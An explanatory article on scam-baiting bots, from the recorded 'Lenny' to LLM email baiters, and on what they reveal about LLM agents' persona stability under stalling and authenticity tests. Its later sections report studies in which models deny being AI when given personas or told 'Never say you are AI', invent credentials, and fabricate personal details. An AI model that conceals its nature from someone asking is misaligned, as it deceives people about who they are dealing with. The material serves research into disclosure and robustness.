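# What scam-baiting bots reveal about the robustness of LLM agents to deliberate stalling

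## What are scam-baiting bots, and what can they show about LLM agents?

Scam-baiting means answering a fraudster while posing as a potential victim. Volunteers have done this by email and telephone for more than twenty years. Some do it for fun, some out of anger at the calls they or their relatives get, and many to keep the fraudster away from people who might pay. A scam-baiting bot, or baiter for short, is a program that does this. Early bots played recordings or sent ready-made replies. The best known of them, Lenny, is a set of audio clips of a confused old man. Newer bots run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

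Human baiters usually want to collect information as well as waste the fraudster's time. Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prank*, interviewed 17 people who bait technical-support fraudsters, callers who pretend to fix a computer to get at its owner's money. Most set out to collect things like bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and phone numbers, and almost all passed their evidence on to banks, phone carriers, police or baiting forums. One interviewee said a typical successful call lasts two to three hours, and the volunteer spends as much time on it as the fraudster does. A bot doesn't take up a volunteer's time in this way, which is why Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, built a mail server that baits fraudsters automatically.

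These bots can also help show how well LLM agents in general cope with deliberate stalling. Companies now give LLMs goals to pursue in long conversations with people, some of whom will delay, repeat themselves, set traps or change the subject. Fraudsters do all of this on purpose, with money at stake, and researchers have published transcripts of some of their conversations.

### Why waste a fraudster's time?

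The simple argument for baiting is that an hour spent on a false victim is an hour not spent on a real one. There is a second argument, less obvious, about what false victims do to the economics of fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated the fraudster as someone with a sorting problem. Out of N people, M are viable, meaning that an attack on them ends in a net gain G. An attack on anybody else costs C and brings in nothing. The density of viable targets is d = M/N. If the fraudster goes after a fraction tp of the viable people (the true positives) and a fraction fp of the rest (the false positives), the expected return is:

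E(R) = (d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

The first term is the gain from victims, and the second is the effort lost on everyone else. Attacking everybody, so that tp and fp both equal 1, is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

A fraudster who cannot profitably attack everybody has to choose targets by visible signs of gullibility. Those signs are imperfect, so avoiding more time-wasters also means passing over more real victims. Suppose G is nine times C, and the signs rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable policy is to attack 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. If one in a hundred is viable, it is to attack 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. The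 number of victims falls about 24-fold, because viable people are ten times rarer and the fraudster attacks a smaller share of them. The drop gets steeper as viable people get rarer. In another of Herley's examples, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims by a factor of 3,500.

Herley explains the absurd emails about West African fortunes the same way. They put off nearly everyone except the most gullible before the scammer spends time on correspondence.

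A baiter is a non-viable target that looks viable, so it lowers d. With the number of real victims fixed, cutting d to a tenth means adding nine convincing false victims for every person already in the pool, which consists of the people who reply and is far smaller than the number who receive the email. The argument also needs C to be greater than zero, because if a reply costs the fraudster nothing, so does a false victim. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that LLMs would let one person with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of frauds in parallel.

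C stays above zero even when text is cheap to generate, because a fraudster can lose more than time. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) built a model in which a successful baiter also makes the fraudster lose a mule account, a bank account used to move stolen money. The average fraud in their model starts to lose money once baiters make up 55 to 60% of those contacted, outnumbering real people. That threshold depends on the payoffs they chose, and they don't present it as a forecast.

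It is hard to say whether baiting has protected many people so far. Chen and colleagues thought Herley seemed to be right in practice, since baited fraudsters tend to end the exchange with angry abuse. That is decent evidence that baiting annoys fraudsters, but much weaker evidence that they find fewer victims. Alsyefi and colleagues concede that the wider effect is difficult to quantify.

### What an LLM baiter consists of

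An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The context window is the amount of text the model can consider at once. Text outside the window can't affect the next token unless another part of the system puts it back in. Context windows used to be far smaller than they are now. In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) showed their bot only twelve example messages from an archive of 658 conversations between fraudsters and human baiters, which contained more than 37,000 messages.

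A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, hidden from the other party. The better of Bajaj and Edwards's two ChatGPT bots had a prompt of seven short sentences, beginning "You are a dull person and gullible person who is easy to persuade". Its other instructions included keeping the conversation going, asking follow-up questions, not giving out personal information and not calling the other party a scammer. Bajaj and Edwards included the last two because the model had given out personal information and called the other party a scammer in pilot runs.

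The instructions usually include a persona, an invented identity that the bot has to maintain. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) wrote 37 personas for Chatterbox, a system that talks with online fraudsters for weeks. Each persona has fixed facts, such as an age, a city, a job, a family and a financial situation. It also has rules of conduct, such as that the character is lonely and trusting and opens up gradually.

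An LLM by itself only returns text. It becomes an LLM agent when someone sets it to pursue a goal over many turns, sometimes with tools. In Chatterbox, software collects incoming messages, passes them to the model, attaches prepared selfies and moves the conversation to WhatsApp when the fraudster asks. People monitor the exchanges and can step in.

A situation is off-distribution if it is unlike those that a model was trained or tested on. Developers train chat models largely on exchanges with users who want help. A scam-baiting bot talks to a scammer, possibly for a month, and its job is to give that person nothing of value. This looks well off-distribution, but it is hard to know from outside how far off it is, because baiting transcripts have been on the public web for years and a model may well have trained on some of them. So when a bot makes a mistake, the unfamiliar situation is one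 of several possible causes.

### Stalling, loops and redirection

Stalling means keeping a conversation going while denying the other party progress toward its goal. For example, a caller asks a woman for her card number. She spends four minutes finding her glasses, then reads out the number of her library card. When he explains that he needs the bank card, she asks whether that is the blue one. Her answers are all friendly, but he still doesn't have the number. A flat refusal would have wasted less of his time, because he would have hung up and called someone else.

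A loop is a stretch of conversation or action that repeats without progress. For example, a bot asks where it should send the money, and the fraudster answers that it must install an app first. The bot agrees, then asks again where it should send the money, and the two are still repeating this exchange twenty messages later. The loop may suit a party that is stalling, but it is a failure for a party that is trying to make progress, at least if that party had something else to try.

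Redirection means moving the other party to another subject, task or channel. Suppose the bot asks for an account number, and the fraudster promises to send it later, then asks how the daughter's wedding went. The bot describes the wedding at length and never returns to the account number. Each reply fits the message before it, so someone checking the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

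### Three cases to keep apart

Work on scam-baiting bots covers three quite different situations, and a result from one may say very little about another.

| Case | Agent under test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted or LLM bot stalls a human fraudster | None: the human is stalled | What keeps a goal-directed person talking | How an LLM behaves when someone stalls it |
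| A human fraudster tests and redirects an LLM baiter | The baiter | Whether an LLM holds on to its persona and goal under real pressure | Exactly what caused a failure, since nobody controls the fraudster |
| A baiter stalls an LLM fraudster | The fraudster | Whether an LLM notices that it is getting nowhere, and what it does then | How human fraudsters behave, or how LLMs cope outside the simulation |

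Many of the headline figures describe the fraudsters rather than the bots. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, ran an LLM baiter for five months and found that 48.7% of fraudsters answered its first message. That figure reflects the fraudsters and the opening message, before the model has had to withstand anything. Conversation length is also hard to interpret, because a long exchange may mean that the bot was good, or that the fraudster was patient, greedy or not paying attention. The replies may not even have come from a person. Bajaj and Edwards got replies from 286 fraudsters and discarded 32 of the conversations because an autoresponder seemed to be writing the other side.

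The same transcripts also show how LLMs behave under pressure. In one 28-day conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues describe, the fraudster asked to change apps in only the twelfth message, later asked for photos, and on day 12 pushed the persona to install a trading app. A request for a photo can also be an authenticity test, an attempt to find out whether the other party is a real person. These conversations are useful tests because no researcher scripted the fraudster's behavior, but the lack of control makes the results harder to interpret. A fraudster who goes quiet may have spotted the bot, lost interest or lost access to the email account. Where staff can step in, a bot may survive partly because of their help.

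Setups in which an LLM plays the fraudster against a baiter come closest to testing how an LLM agent copes with deliberate stalling. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 phone calls, 100 with each of three LLMs, and capped each call at 50 turns. Researchers can rerun a simulated call, change one thing and label every move. But the study also gave the fraudster ten strategies to choose from, including hanging up, and a record of how well its moves had worked in earlier games. Both gave the agent considerable help in quitting at a sensible moment.

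The scores are also hard to interpret because the same model played both sides of each call. The fraudster won 88% of games when the model was Mixtral and 41% when it was DeepSeek, which could mean DeepSeek is a better baiter than Mixtral, a worse fraudster, or both. The third model was GPT-4, and all three are well behind the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Why a baiter's aims conflict

A scam-baiting bot is a goal-directed agent, even though it plays someone with no plan. It has to stay credible, prolong the conversation and obtain details that a bank or the police can use, and an action that helps with one of these goals often hurts another.

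Basta and colleagues list prolonging a call while staying believable among the main problems of automated baiting. A fraudster may believe an excuse about lost glasses once, but is likely to grow suspicious by the fourth time. Doing what the fraudster asks keeps the persona believable but brings the end of the call closer. In the researchers' simulation, the baiter can prolong the call by giving the fraudster invented card details, but the call ends once the fraudster has the full set.

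Trying to get information makes the task harder still. Satyam and colleagues model a fraud as a series of stages that runs from building trust, through a cover story and a request for payment, to disclosure, where the fraudster reveals the account to pay into. The baiter is after the information revealed in this last stage, which the fraudster reaches only while the other party still looks like a victim. A baiter that only stalls may therefore never get an account number, so it has to let the fraud at least appear to move forward.

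Asking outright is risky too, because the question is itself a piece of evidence. In the model, the fraudster updates by Bayes' rule after every turn. If p is the fraudster's probability that the other party is a real victim, the new probability is:

p′ = P(signal | victim) · p / [P(signal | victim) · p + P(signal | baiter) · (1 − p)]

The signal here is what each of the bot's messages reveals about whether it is a real victim. Suppose a fraudster is initially 70% sure that the bot is a victim, and the bot asks a question that a baiter is twice as likely to ask as a victim (the factor of two is made up for illustration). This probability, p, drops to 54%, and after two more such questions it is 23%. On every turn, the bot has to decide whether to probe or avoid suspicion, without ever seeing p.

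Human baiters' one way out of the conflict is to stop. About half of the baiters Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed described ending a call once they had the information they wanted, without revealing themselves. A bot instructed to keep the conversation going has no such stopping point unless its designers build one in.

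## How did bots that understood nothing keep callers talking?

Lenny, the recorded old man, has no speech recognition and no language model. According to VICE's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, an anonymous IT worker made the first version in 2009 to deal with sales calls to his company. A former programmer known as Mango has run a free public copy since 2013. People who get an unwanted call transfer it to Lenny's number, or add Lenny to the call and mute themselves.

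The program plays sixteen clips in a fixed order. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) describes how it works. The program plays a greeting, "Hello, this is Lenny", and waits for the caller to speak. Once the caller has been silent for 1.55 seconds, it plays the next clip. If the caller doesn't respond for seven seconds, it plays "Hello?" until he does. After the sixteenth clip it goes back to the fifth, and it repeats the last twelve until the caller hangs up. The program reacts only to the caller's silences, so what he says has no effect on which clip it plays.

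### How long callers stayed, and how many caught on

Mango had put 487 recordings of these calls on YouTube. Sahin and colleagues picked 200 of them at random, keeping the same spread of lengths, added a few outliers such as an hour-long call, and had the calls professionally transcribed. Only 59 of the 200 were scams. The rest were telemarketing and fundraising calls, so most of what we know about Lenny concerns salespeople.

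The average caller in this sample stayed for 10 minutes and 13 seconds. The two sides took about 58 turns between them, and the caller heard 27 clips, or 1.7 times the whole script. The clips began to repeat in 72% of the calls.

Few callers concluded from the repetition that Lenny was a recording. In 11 calls, the caller said he was talking to a recording or an automated system, which is the source of the 5% in the paper's abstract. Another five noticed the repetition and said something was wrong with Lenny. Seven thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked if he was playing a prank. In one published transcript, a caller named Michael was selling home repairs. The clips started to repeat after 6 minutes and 43 seconds, but Michael talked for about two more minutes before he said this might be a recording. He then stayed on for another two, joking that he was paid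 by the hour.

The 5% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out callers who realized they were talking to a bot but hung up without saying so.

A very different figure, that about 75% of callers see through Lenny within two minutes, is often repeated but comes from a misreading of the same study. Sahin and colleagues also had the server's log of 19,402 calls over 18 months, and 78% of those calls lasted less than two minutes. Many of these were failed transfers, and even more were either calls from automatic dialers that never connected an agent or calls that the caller dropped. VICE reported in 2018 that over three-quarters of forwarded calls "last only two minutes", which is roughly right. A few days later, Jeffrey wrote in *Lenny is a chatbot that trolls telemarketers* that about 75% of telemarketers "figure out they have been duped" after about two minutes. But the log has only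 dates, times and durations, so we can't tell from it what any caller figured out.

The YouTube calls were unusually long. Mango chose which recordings to publish, by criteria that changed over three years. In the log, the 4,094 calls that ran past two minutes averaged 5.6 minutes, about half as long as the published ones, and Mango told VICE that only 1 to 2% of all calls last more than ten minutes. Lenny still used up more than 385 hours of callers' time in those 18 months.

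### Why vague replies prolong a conversation

Sahin and colleagues explain Lenny's success with conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of talk to learn how people take turns and sort out misunderstandings. Many turns come in pairs. A question calls for an answer, and an offer calls for acceptance or refusal. People therefore expect whatever follows a question to answer it.

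Lenny's first clips take advantage of this. In the transcript of a credit-card scam, a man calling himself Adam began by asking Lenny to confirm that he had "pressed one" to get a lower interest rate. In the second clip, Lenny complains that he can barely hear. Adam repeated the question, and the third clip answered it with "yes, yes, yes". Sales scripts are full of questions like this, so a recording that agrees at the right moment suits many of them.

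A single clip of Lenny complaining about his hearing also gets the caller to say everything again. Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in hearing or understanding. When a listener signals trouble, the speaker can repeat or reword the message, and Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, found this system in all 12 languages they compared. Relieu, Sahin and Francillon (2019), in *Lenny the bot as a resource for sequential analysis*, show callers accepting responsibility for the trouble and speaking louder. A caller who speaks louder is treating Lenny as someone who can hear, but the paper's claim that this puts Lenny's humanity "beyond any doubt" is too strong, given the 11 callers who recognized a recording.

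*The multimodal nature of communicative efficiency in social interaction* (2022) measured the effort that pairs of people put into clearing up a misunderstanding. Open requests for clarification, such as "what?", took the most effort, with an average score of 3.51. Suggestions that the other person only had to confirm, such as "you mean the blue one?", scored 1.37. People seem to avoid open requests, which made up only 6.3% of the total. Lenny's script has three of them in a row. Michael asked whether the work was inside or outside the house, asked again, laughed and asked a third time. Then he dropped the question and offered to send someone round at 2:30, and Lenny's next clip was "yes, yes, yes".

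After a few short clips, Lenny tells a long story. He says it's funny that the caller should ring, because his third eldest, Larissa, was talking about this very thing last week. He adds that she was the first in the family to go to university and they're all quite proud of her, then asks what more the caller can tell him. Relieu, Sahin and Francillon (2019), in *"Doing being" an ordinary human callee*, found that callers often respond to the feelings in the first part of the story. The second part then confirms that the call is about something the family cares about. The story takes up half a minute of the caller's time, but it also invites him to go on with his pitch.

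Lenny hesitates, restarts his sentences and sounds old, so when a reply doesn't fit, a caller can put it down to bad hearing or a failing memory. People will look for sense even in random answers. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had ten students discuss their personal problems with an unseen adviser who answered only yes or no, at random. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, the students generally felt that the advice was helpful, and when an answer was especially bizarre they decided that the adviser was antisocial. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes how Garfinkel applied the same idea to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which he thought felt human because its users were so good at making sense of things. A salesman has a further reason to be charitable, since a slow but friendly customer may still buy something.

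The method works less well when the caller needs specific information. An alarm salesperson who asked whether Lenny had a security system wouldn't accept his enthusiastic yes as an answer and kept repeating the question. Sahin and colleagues found very few cases like this in the openings they studied. They still advised anyone building a similar bot to record at least twenty clips, because looping through them may give the bot away.

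### Stalling by email

Email gives a bot more time to reply, but it also leaves the fraudster a written record to reread. Netsafe (2017), a New Zealand online-safety charity, announced an email baiter called Re:scam that would keep answering until the scammer stopped. Netsafe described it as artificially intelligent, with several personas, a sense of humor and deliberate grammatical mistakes. Chen and colleagues say it chose at random from a series of canned replies.

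Re:scam's totals are impressive but hard to check. The Independent's *Email scammers targeted by new bot that inundates them with endless annoying questions* reported that, by Netsafe's calculations, 16,000 emails had wasted 25 days of scammers' time, or a little over two minutes per email. Netsafe's *Cat and mouse game aims to trick scammers* (2024) put the final total at more than a million emails and five years, or about 2.6 minutes per email. The rates are so close that Netsafe may have assumed a few minutes for each email. Netsafe relaunched Re:scam with newer AI in 2024, and its *Building New Zealand's next generation of scam support and online safety* (2026) credits this version with over 20,000 conversations and 9,000 hours, again without explaining how Netsafe counted the hours.

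Chen and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, but they published the conversations. Their mail server collected scam emails from public databases and assigned each sender to one of three ways of replying:

- **Templates:** A classifier sorted the email into one of five types of scam, and the server sent a random prewritten reply for that type.
- **Baiting generator:** GPT-Neo, an early open language model, wrote the reply. Chen and colleagues had trained it further on their archive of human baiters' emails.
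- **Business-and-baiting generator:** This was the same model, trained first on emails from the energy company Enron and then on the baiting archive.

Chen and colleagues used a version of GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is tiny by current standards. Between July 12 and August 20, 2022, the server wrote to 877 scammers, and 130 of them (15%) replied. They then removed every conversation with more than two duplicate replies, since the repetition suggested an autoresponder. They report 54 valid conversations, although their figures for the three methods add up to 53.

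| Method | Valid conversations | Replies from scammers | Replies per conversation | Longest time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 20 | 49 | 2.45 | 17 days |
| Baiting generator | 16 | 33 | 2.06 | 17 days |
| Business-and-baiting generator | 17 | 68 | 4.00 | 21 days |

Chen and colleagues concluded that templates are best at attracting replies and generated text is better at prolonging conversations. The evidence for both is thin. Each method had roughly 290 scammers to approach, so a lead of three or four conversations could easily be chance. The business-and-baiting generator's high average comes from two conversations of 23 and 15 rounds. Without them, it averages about two replies per conversation, no better than the others. The time spans are also a poor measure of wasted effort, because they include days when nobody wrote. The 23-round conversation lasted only about seven hours.

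The templates failed by not answering the scammer's questions and by ignoring the scammer's answers. In one exchange, the bot asked about potential risks, the scammer replied that there weren't any, and the bot asked about the risks twice more. The generators could follow a change of subject, but they often wrote nonsense. They also tended to copy the scammer's spelling mistakes, which made the text worse as the conversation went on. The baiting generator sometimes turned hostile, and in one case it told a scammer, "You will regret it".

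In the 23-round conversation, the scammer began with a story about money waiting in a bank. When the bot mentioned a trip to London, he asked for its air ticket, then offered to arrange one for a fee, and finally demanded $2,500. The transcript doesn't clearly show why he stopped replying. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a completely meaningless sentence from the bot, but after the bot wrote "Welcome, uffs, goodFoo, yo boxes", the scammer told it to pay for the shipment. He went quiet only after two later messages, which were muddled but more readable. The poor text surely contributed, and he had said earlier that he didn't understand, but by then he had also spent an afternoon asking for money without getting any. Later email baiters built on ChatGPT write fluently but have different problems.

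In February and March 2023, Chen and colleagues ran two copies of the server against the same 374 scammers. Ninety-two replied to at least one copy, and 27 had conversations with both.

### What depends on the caller being human

All of these bots leave the work to the caller, who wants something from the conversation. A bot only has to produce a message that could plausibly follow the last one, while the caller has to ask, interpret the answer and ask again. The same would be true of any caller with a goal, including a program. An agent that judges each reply only by whether it fits the previous message could keep asking for a long time. It could also mistake agreement for progress, as Michael did when he came to believe he had a three o'clock appointment with Lenny and his wife, though he still didn't know what work they wanted.

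Callers seem to give up sooner when they need something they can check. In Sahin and colleagues' sample, scam calls were significantly shorter than telemarketing or fundraising calls, and 89% of scammers hung up without a proper goodbye. Technical-support scammers were the rudest. All hung up this way and 20% swore, probably because Lenny didn't follow their instructions. A scammer who tells someone to open a program soon finds out that it hasn't happened, whereas a salesman can hear yes several times before he notices that it means nothing. Software agents may well show the same difference.

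Much of the rest depends on human feelings and circumstances. Some callers were too polite to hang up on an old man, so they pretended that they couldn't hear him or had a meeting to go to. Two of the callers who recognized the recording said they were being paid for the call anyway. Irritation limited how much time others wasted. Adam told Lenny to get his card seven times in about two and a half minutes, and the last time he asked whether he should hang up. The call ended before any clip repeated. An LLM in Adam's place would have no wages to earn and might have nothing like his impatience, so how often it repeated the request would depend on its training and instructions.

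## Why do LLM baiters break character?

Lenny and the template bots could never reveal that they were machines, because people had written all their lines. An LLM writes its own lines, and any of them may contradict the persona, which is called breaking character. Bajaj and Edwards name this as the main reason fraudsters ended conversations with their two ChatGPT baiters in 2023. The bots either accused the fraudster of running a scam or revealed that they weren't people.

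### The 2023 email experiment

Bajaj and Edwards ran their baiters for 28 days in April and May 2023 and wrote to 819 email addresses used by fraudsters. They reused Chen and colleagues' mail server, which randomly assigned each address to one of three baiters. The control replied with Chen and colleagues' templates. The other two used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The first had only the seven-sentence prompt about a dull, gullible person. The second had twelve messages from human baiting conversations to imitate and three short instructions, one of which was "You are a person and not a language model".

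Once Bajaj and Edwards had removed the probable autoresponders, 254 conversations remained.

| Method | Conversations | Average replies from the fraudster | Median | Most replies | Average time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 93 | 5.38 | 3 | 36 | 2.8 days |
| Instructions and examples | 88 | 3.56 | 2 | 24 | 1.4 days |
| Templates (control) | 73 | 3.78 | 2 | 31 | 1.3 days |

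The bot with instructions alone did best on every measure, but its lead was smaller by median than by average, because a minority of long conversations pulled the average up. A typical fraudster sent it three replies instead of two.

Bajaj and Edwards concluded, to their surprise, that the examples made the bot less effective. But the prompt with examples also left out the gullible persona and the instructions to keep the conversation going and ask follow-up questions. Any of these omissions could explain the shorter conversations.

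It is even harder to say how much better ChatGPT was than the small GPT-Neo model in Chen and colleagues' study, because the templates also did much better the second time. They started conversations with about 7% of addresses in the earlier study and 27% in the later one. The average number of replies per conversation rose by about half, and the maximum rose from 5 to 31. The templates hadn't changed, so something else must have, perhaps the season or the mix of fraudsters, and it probably helped the ChatGPT bots too.

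Dividing each bot's average by that of its own control doesn't solve the problem. The better ChatGPT bot got 1.4 times as many replies per conversation as the templates, while the best GPT-Neo bot got 1.6 times as many. But the GPT-Neo figure depends on two unusually long conversations, so its higher ratio isn't good evidence that it was the better conversationalist. The comparison within the 2023 experiment is more trustworthy because fraudsters were assigned to bots at random.

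### What set off each failure

The instructions-only bot's most common fault was accusing the fraudster, against the instructions in its prompt. Cambiaso and Caviglione had seen the same behavior a few months earlier in *Scamming the Scammers*, a small trial with 11 scammers. When they gave ChatGPT only a scam email, it produced a warning instead of a reply, so they added a preamble that explicitly asked for an answer. The scam text itself therefore seems to trigger the behavior. Many of the fraudsters in Bajaj and Edwards's study left the conversation after an accusation. Others had a defense ready and tried to prove that they were legitimate, which used up more of their time.

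Both ChatGPT bots also said they were AI, usually when a fraudster asked for a WhatsApp contact or for some act in the real world. In one reply, the bot apologized and explained that it was an AI language model without a WhatsApp account. A persona could have refused the request for a phone contact just as well by saying that her grandson had never set up WhatsApp for her. Some fraudsters left at this point, but others carried on as if they hadn't noticed. Like the callers who blamed Lenny's hearing, one fraudster assumed he was dealing with a person. He insisted that there was no such thing as an AI language model and told the bot to stop acting funny and send its details.

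The bots sometimes made up personal details, again against instructions. The details were obviously fake, and some fraudsters gave up when they saw them, while others tried to verify them and then asked the bot to check what it had sent. Unlike the first two failures, this one was arguably in character, because a gullible victim would send her address. The prompt also contained conflicting instructions, since it included the line "You want to share information" but prohibited giving any personal information.

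Cambiaso and Caviglione had the same trouble with invented details and told ChatGPT to stop supplying them. In a later email, the bot declined to give its name and address in writing but offered to speak by phone or meet in person. So the scammer asked for its phone number, which the bot couldn't safely provide either.

In the most interesting failure, a fraudster who suspected that he was writing to a bot asked it to send back the first email it had received. This is a very good authenticity test because it takes the fraudster one sentence, and a real person only has to scroll down to pass it. Bajaj and Edwards had given their bots only the latest email, so the bot had no first email to send, and no wording of the persona could have helped.

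The bots' lack of memory also kept conversations going. The bots repeatedly asked questions that the fraudsters had already answered, which made them look forgetful or confused. Several fraudsters were plainly annoyed but wrote back anyway. A current model can hold a whole correspondence in its context window, so it should pass the first-email test if the operator supplies the history, but it would then have to fake the forgetfulness.

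Bajaj and Edwards don't say how often each of these failures occurred, so their experiment can show what makes a baiter break character but not how likely that is.

### Why the assistant shows through

Randomness in text generation can't fully explain why the bots broke their instructions, although Bajaj and Edwards attribute the failures to it. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next token, to a low 0.2. Random slips should also turn up anywhere in a conversation, but the bots announced that they were AI after particular kinds of request.

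A likelier cause, which their experiment didn't test, is a conflict between the role and the model's training. A model learns to imitate a gullible pensioner by predicting text from many kinds of writers, but its later training favors one character, an honest assistant that refuses some requests and otherwise tries to help. Both the persona and this training influence every token, but the persona is only a few sentences in the context window, while the training has changed the model itself.

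For most of a baiting conversation, a model playing a victim can write much the same text as it would as an assistant. Either could send a polite email asking how the payment works. The roles differ when the scammer asks for a WhatsApp number. The prompt doesn't mention WhatsApp, but in training the model has probably seen many users ask for things a chatbot can't do, where the right answer starts by saying that it is an AI. The same explanation fits the other failures, since an assistant is being helpful when it warns someone about a scam or fills in requested details.

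*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this default character inside three open models. The researchers had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. These averages differed most along a line with roles such as ghost and bard at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. The model's ordinary assistant character sat close to the consultant end. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that end, the models became more likely to claim to be someone else.

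They conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. However, the drift they studied was mostly in the opposite direction from a baiter's. An assistant would take on an odder persona during emotional conversations or talk about its own nature. Practical tasks such as coding kept the models close to the assistant character.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) shows the return to the assistant more directly. It had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The models lost their personas in both, but more so when asked for help. Their answers came to resemble those they gave with no persona, including phrases about being an AI. The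 larger models drifted less, but they still drifted. Every conversation fitted inside the context window, so the persona description was still available to the models.

A fraudster mixes small talk with requests for action, such as asking about the family and then asking the bot to install an app. This evidence suggests that the requests are more likely to make the bot break character, even apart from the fact that it can't install anything.

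Models also resist some roles more than others. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models' portrayals of villains less convincing. Spokoyny and colleagues encountered refusals even while building Chatterbox, whose characters are merely lonely and trusting.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often models stay in character. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models (which anyone can download) how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three similar questions. With no persona, or as an ordinary AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When told to play a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they did so in 36.2%. Some models playing the neurosurgeon described medical school and years of surgery.

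Diep then varied the neurosurgeon's instructions:

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The general appeal to honesty barely changed the rate, while a sentence about the exact situation nearly tripled it. Diep doesn't claim to know what happens inside the models. But if instructions to conceal work the same way, "You are a person" would be a weak defense against a request for a WhatsApp number, because it doesn't specify what a person without WhatsApp would say.

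### Which failures would be good conduct elsewhere?

Admitting to being an AI ruins a baiting conversation, but a model should do it almost anywhere else. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should say it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, whatever role it is playing. The paper distinguishes between a model's role and its identity. A model can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a role it can play, but it can't truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?".

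The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act already require services to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and a website can do this with a label. Gausen and colleagues argue that a fraudster will leave the label off, but would find it harder to remove a habit of disclosing when asked that the developer had trained into the model. They concede that this doesn't protect people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a ransom demand in a clone of their child's voice.

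Scam baiters and romance fraudsters who run their conversations through an LLM both need a model that keeps claiming to be human when a suspicious person asks. The model receives only text, and an operator can write anything in a system prompt, so it has no dependable way to distinguish a bank's baiting project from a fraud. A developer that made its public model perfect for baiters would also make it very good for fraudsters.

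Accusing the other party of running a scam is similar. A person who shows ChatGPT a suspicious email usually wants to be told that it is a scam, and the warning is a nuisance only to someone who already knows. Made-up personal details are harder to excuse in any setting, because an invented phone number or address may belong to a real person. Failing to find the first email doesn't help anyone either. If a company ran an agent openly as an AI, only the made-up details and the failure to find the email would be faults, so a count of broken personas would overstate how badly the agent performs under pressure.

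### What newer models do under questioning

Tests of more recent models mostly measure whether they admit to being AI when asked, and the answer depends heavily on their instructions. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 different wordings. Nearly all of the models admitted it almost every time when told only to be helpful assistants. When given a one-line role, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. When also told never to say that they were AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo had revealed that it was an AI without being asked, even though its instructions said it was a person.

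*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, uses questions that people wrote when asked how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent, an AI companion or a match on a dating site. The role prompts contained no instructions about whether to reveal being an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI 92% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o and 8% for Mistral Large. Newer models aren't always more open (Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted it about 30% of the time), and the developer's choices seem to matter more than the release date.

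Models admitted to being AI in only 17% of dating conversations and 23% of financial scam conversations, the settings closest to baiting. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. So a bot that stays in character when one fraudster asks "are you a robot?" could easily break character when another phrases the question differently.

In a follow-up on the most candid models, the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced admissions of being AI to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had admitted it nearly 90% of the time with no role, fell below 5%. This instruction would help a baiter greatly, but it may not be enough for a month of conversation. If a bot admitted being AI in 5% of its answers, independently each time, asking it ten times would expose it about 40% of the time. *RealityTest* also varied the length of the conversation before the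 question, up to 20 turns, and admissions rose in some settings and fell in others.

A baiter faces more than direct questions about whether it is an AI. Only 31% of the people who contributed to *RealityTest* asked outright. Others asked about the other party's life or wanted a photo or a video call, which is closer to what gave the 2023 bots away. Some newer models still reveal themselves without being asked directly. In the social-media setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed that it was an AI in 61% of its answers to personal questions such as "Are you married?", while GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

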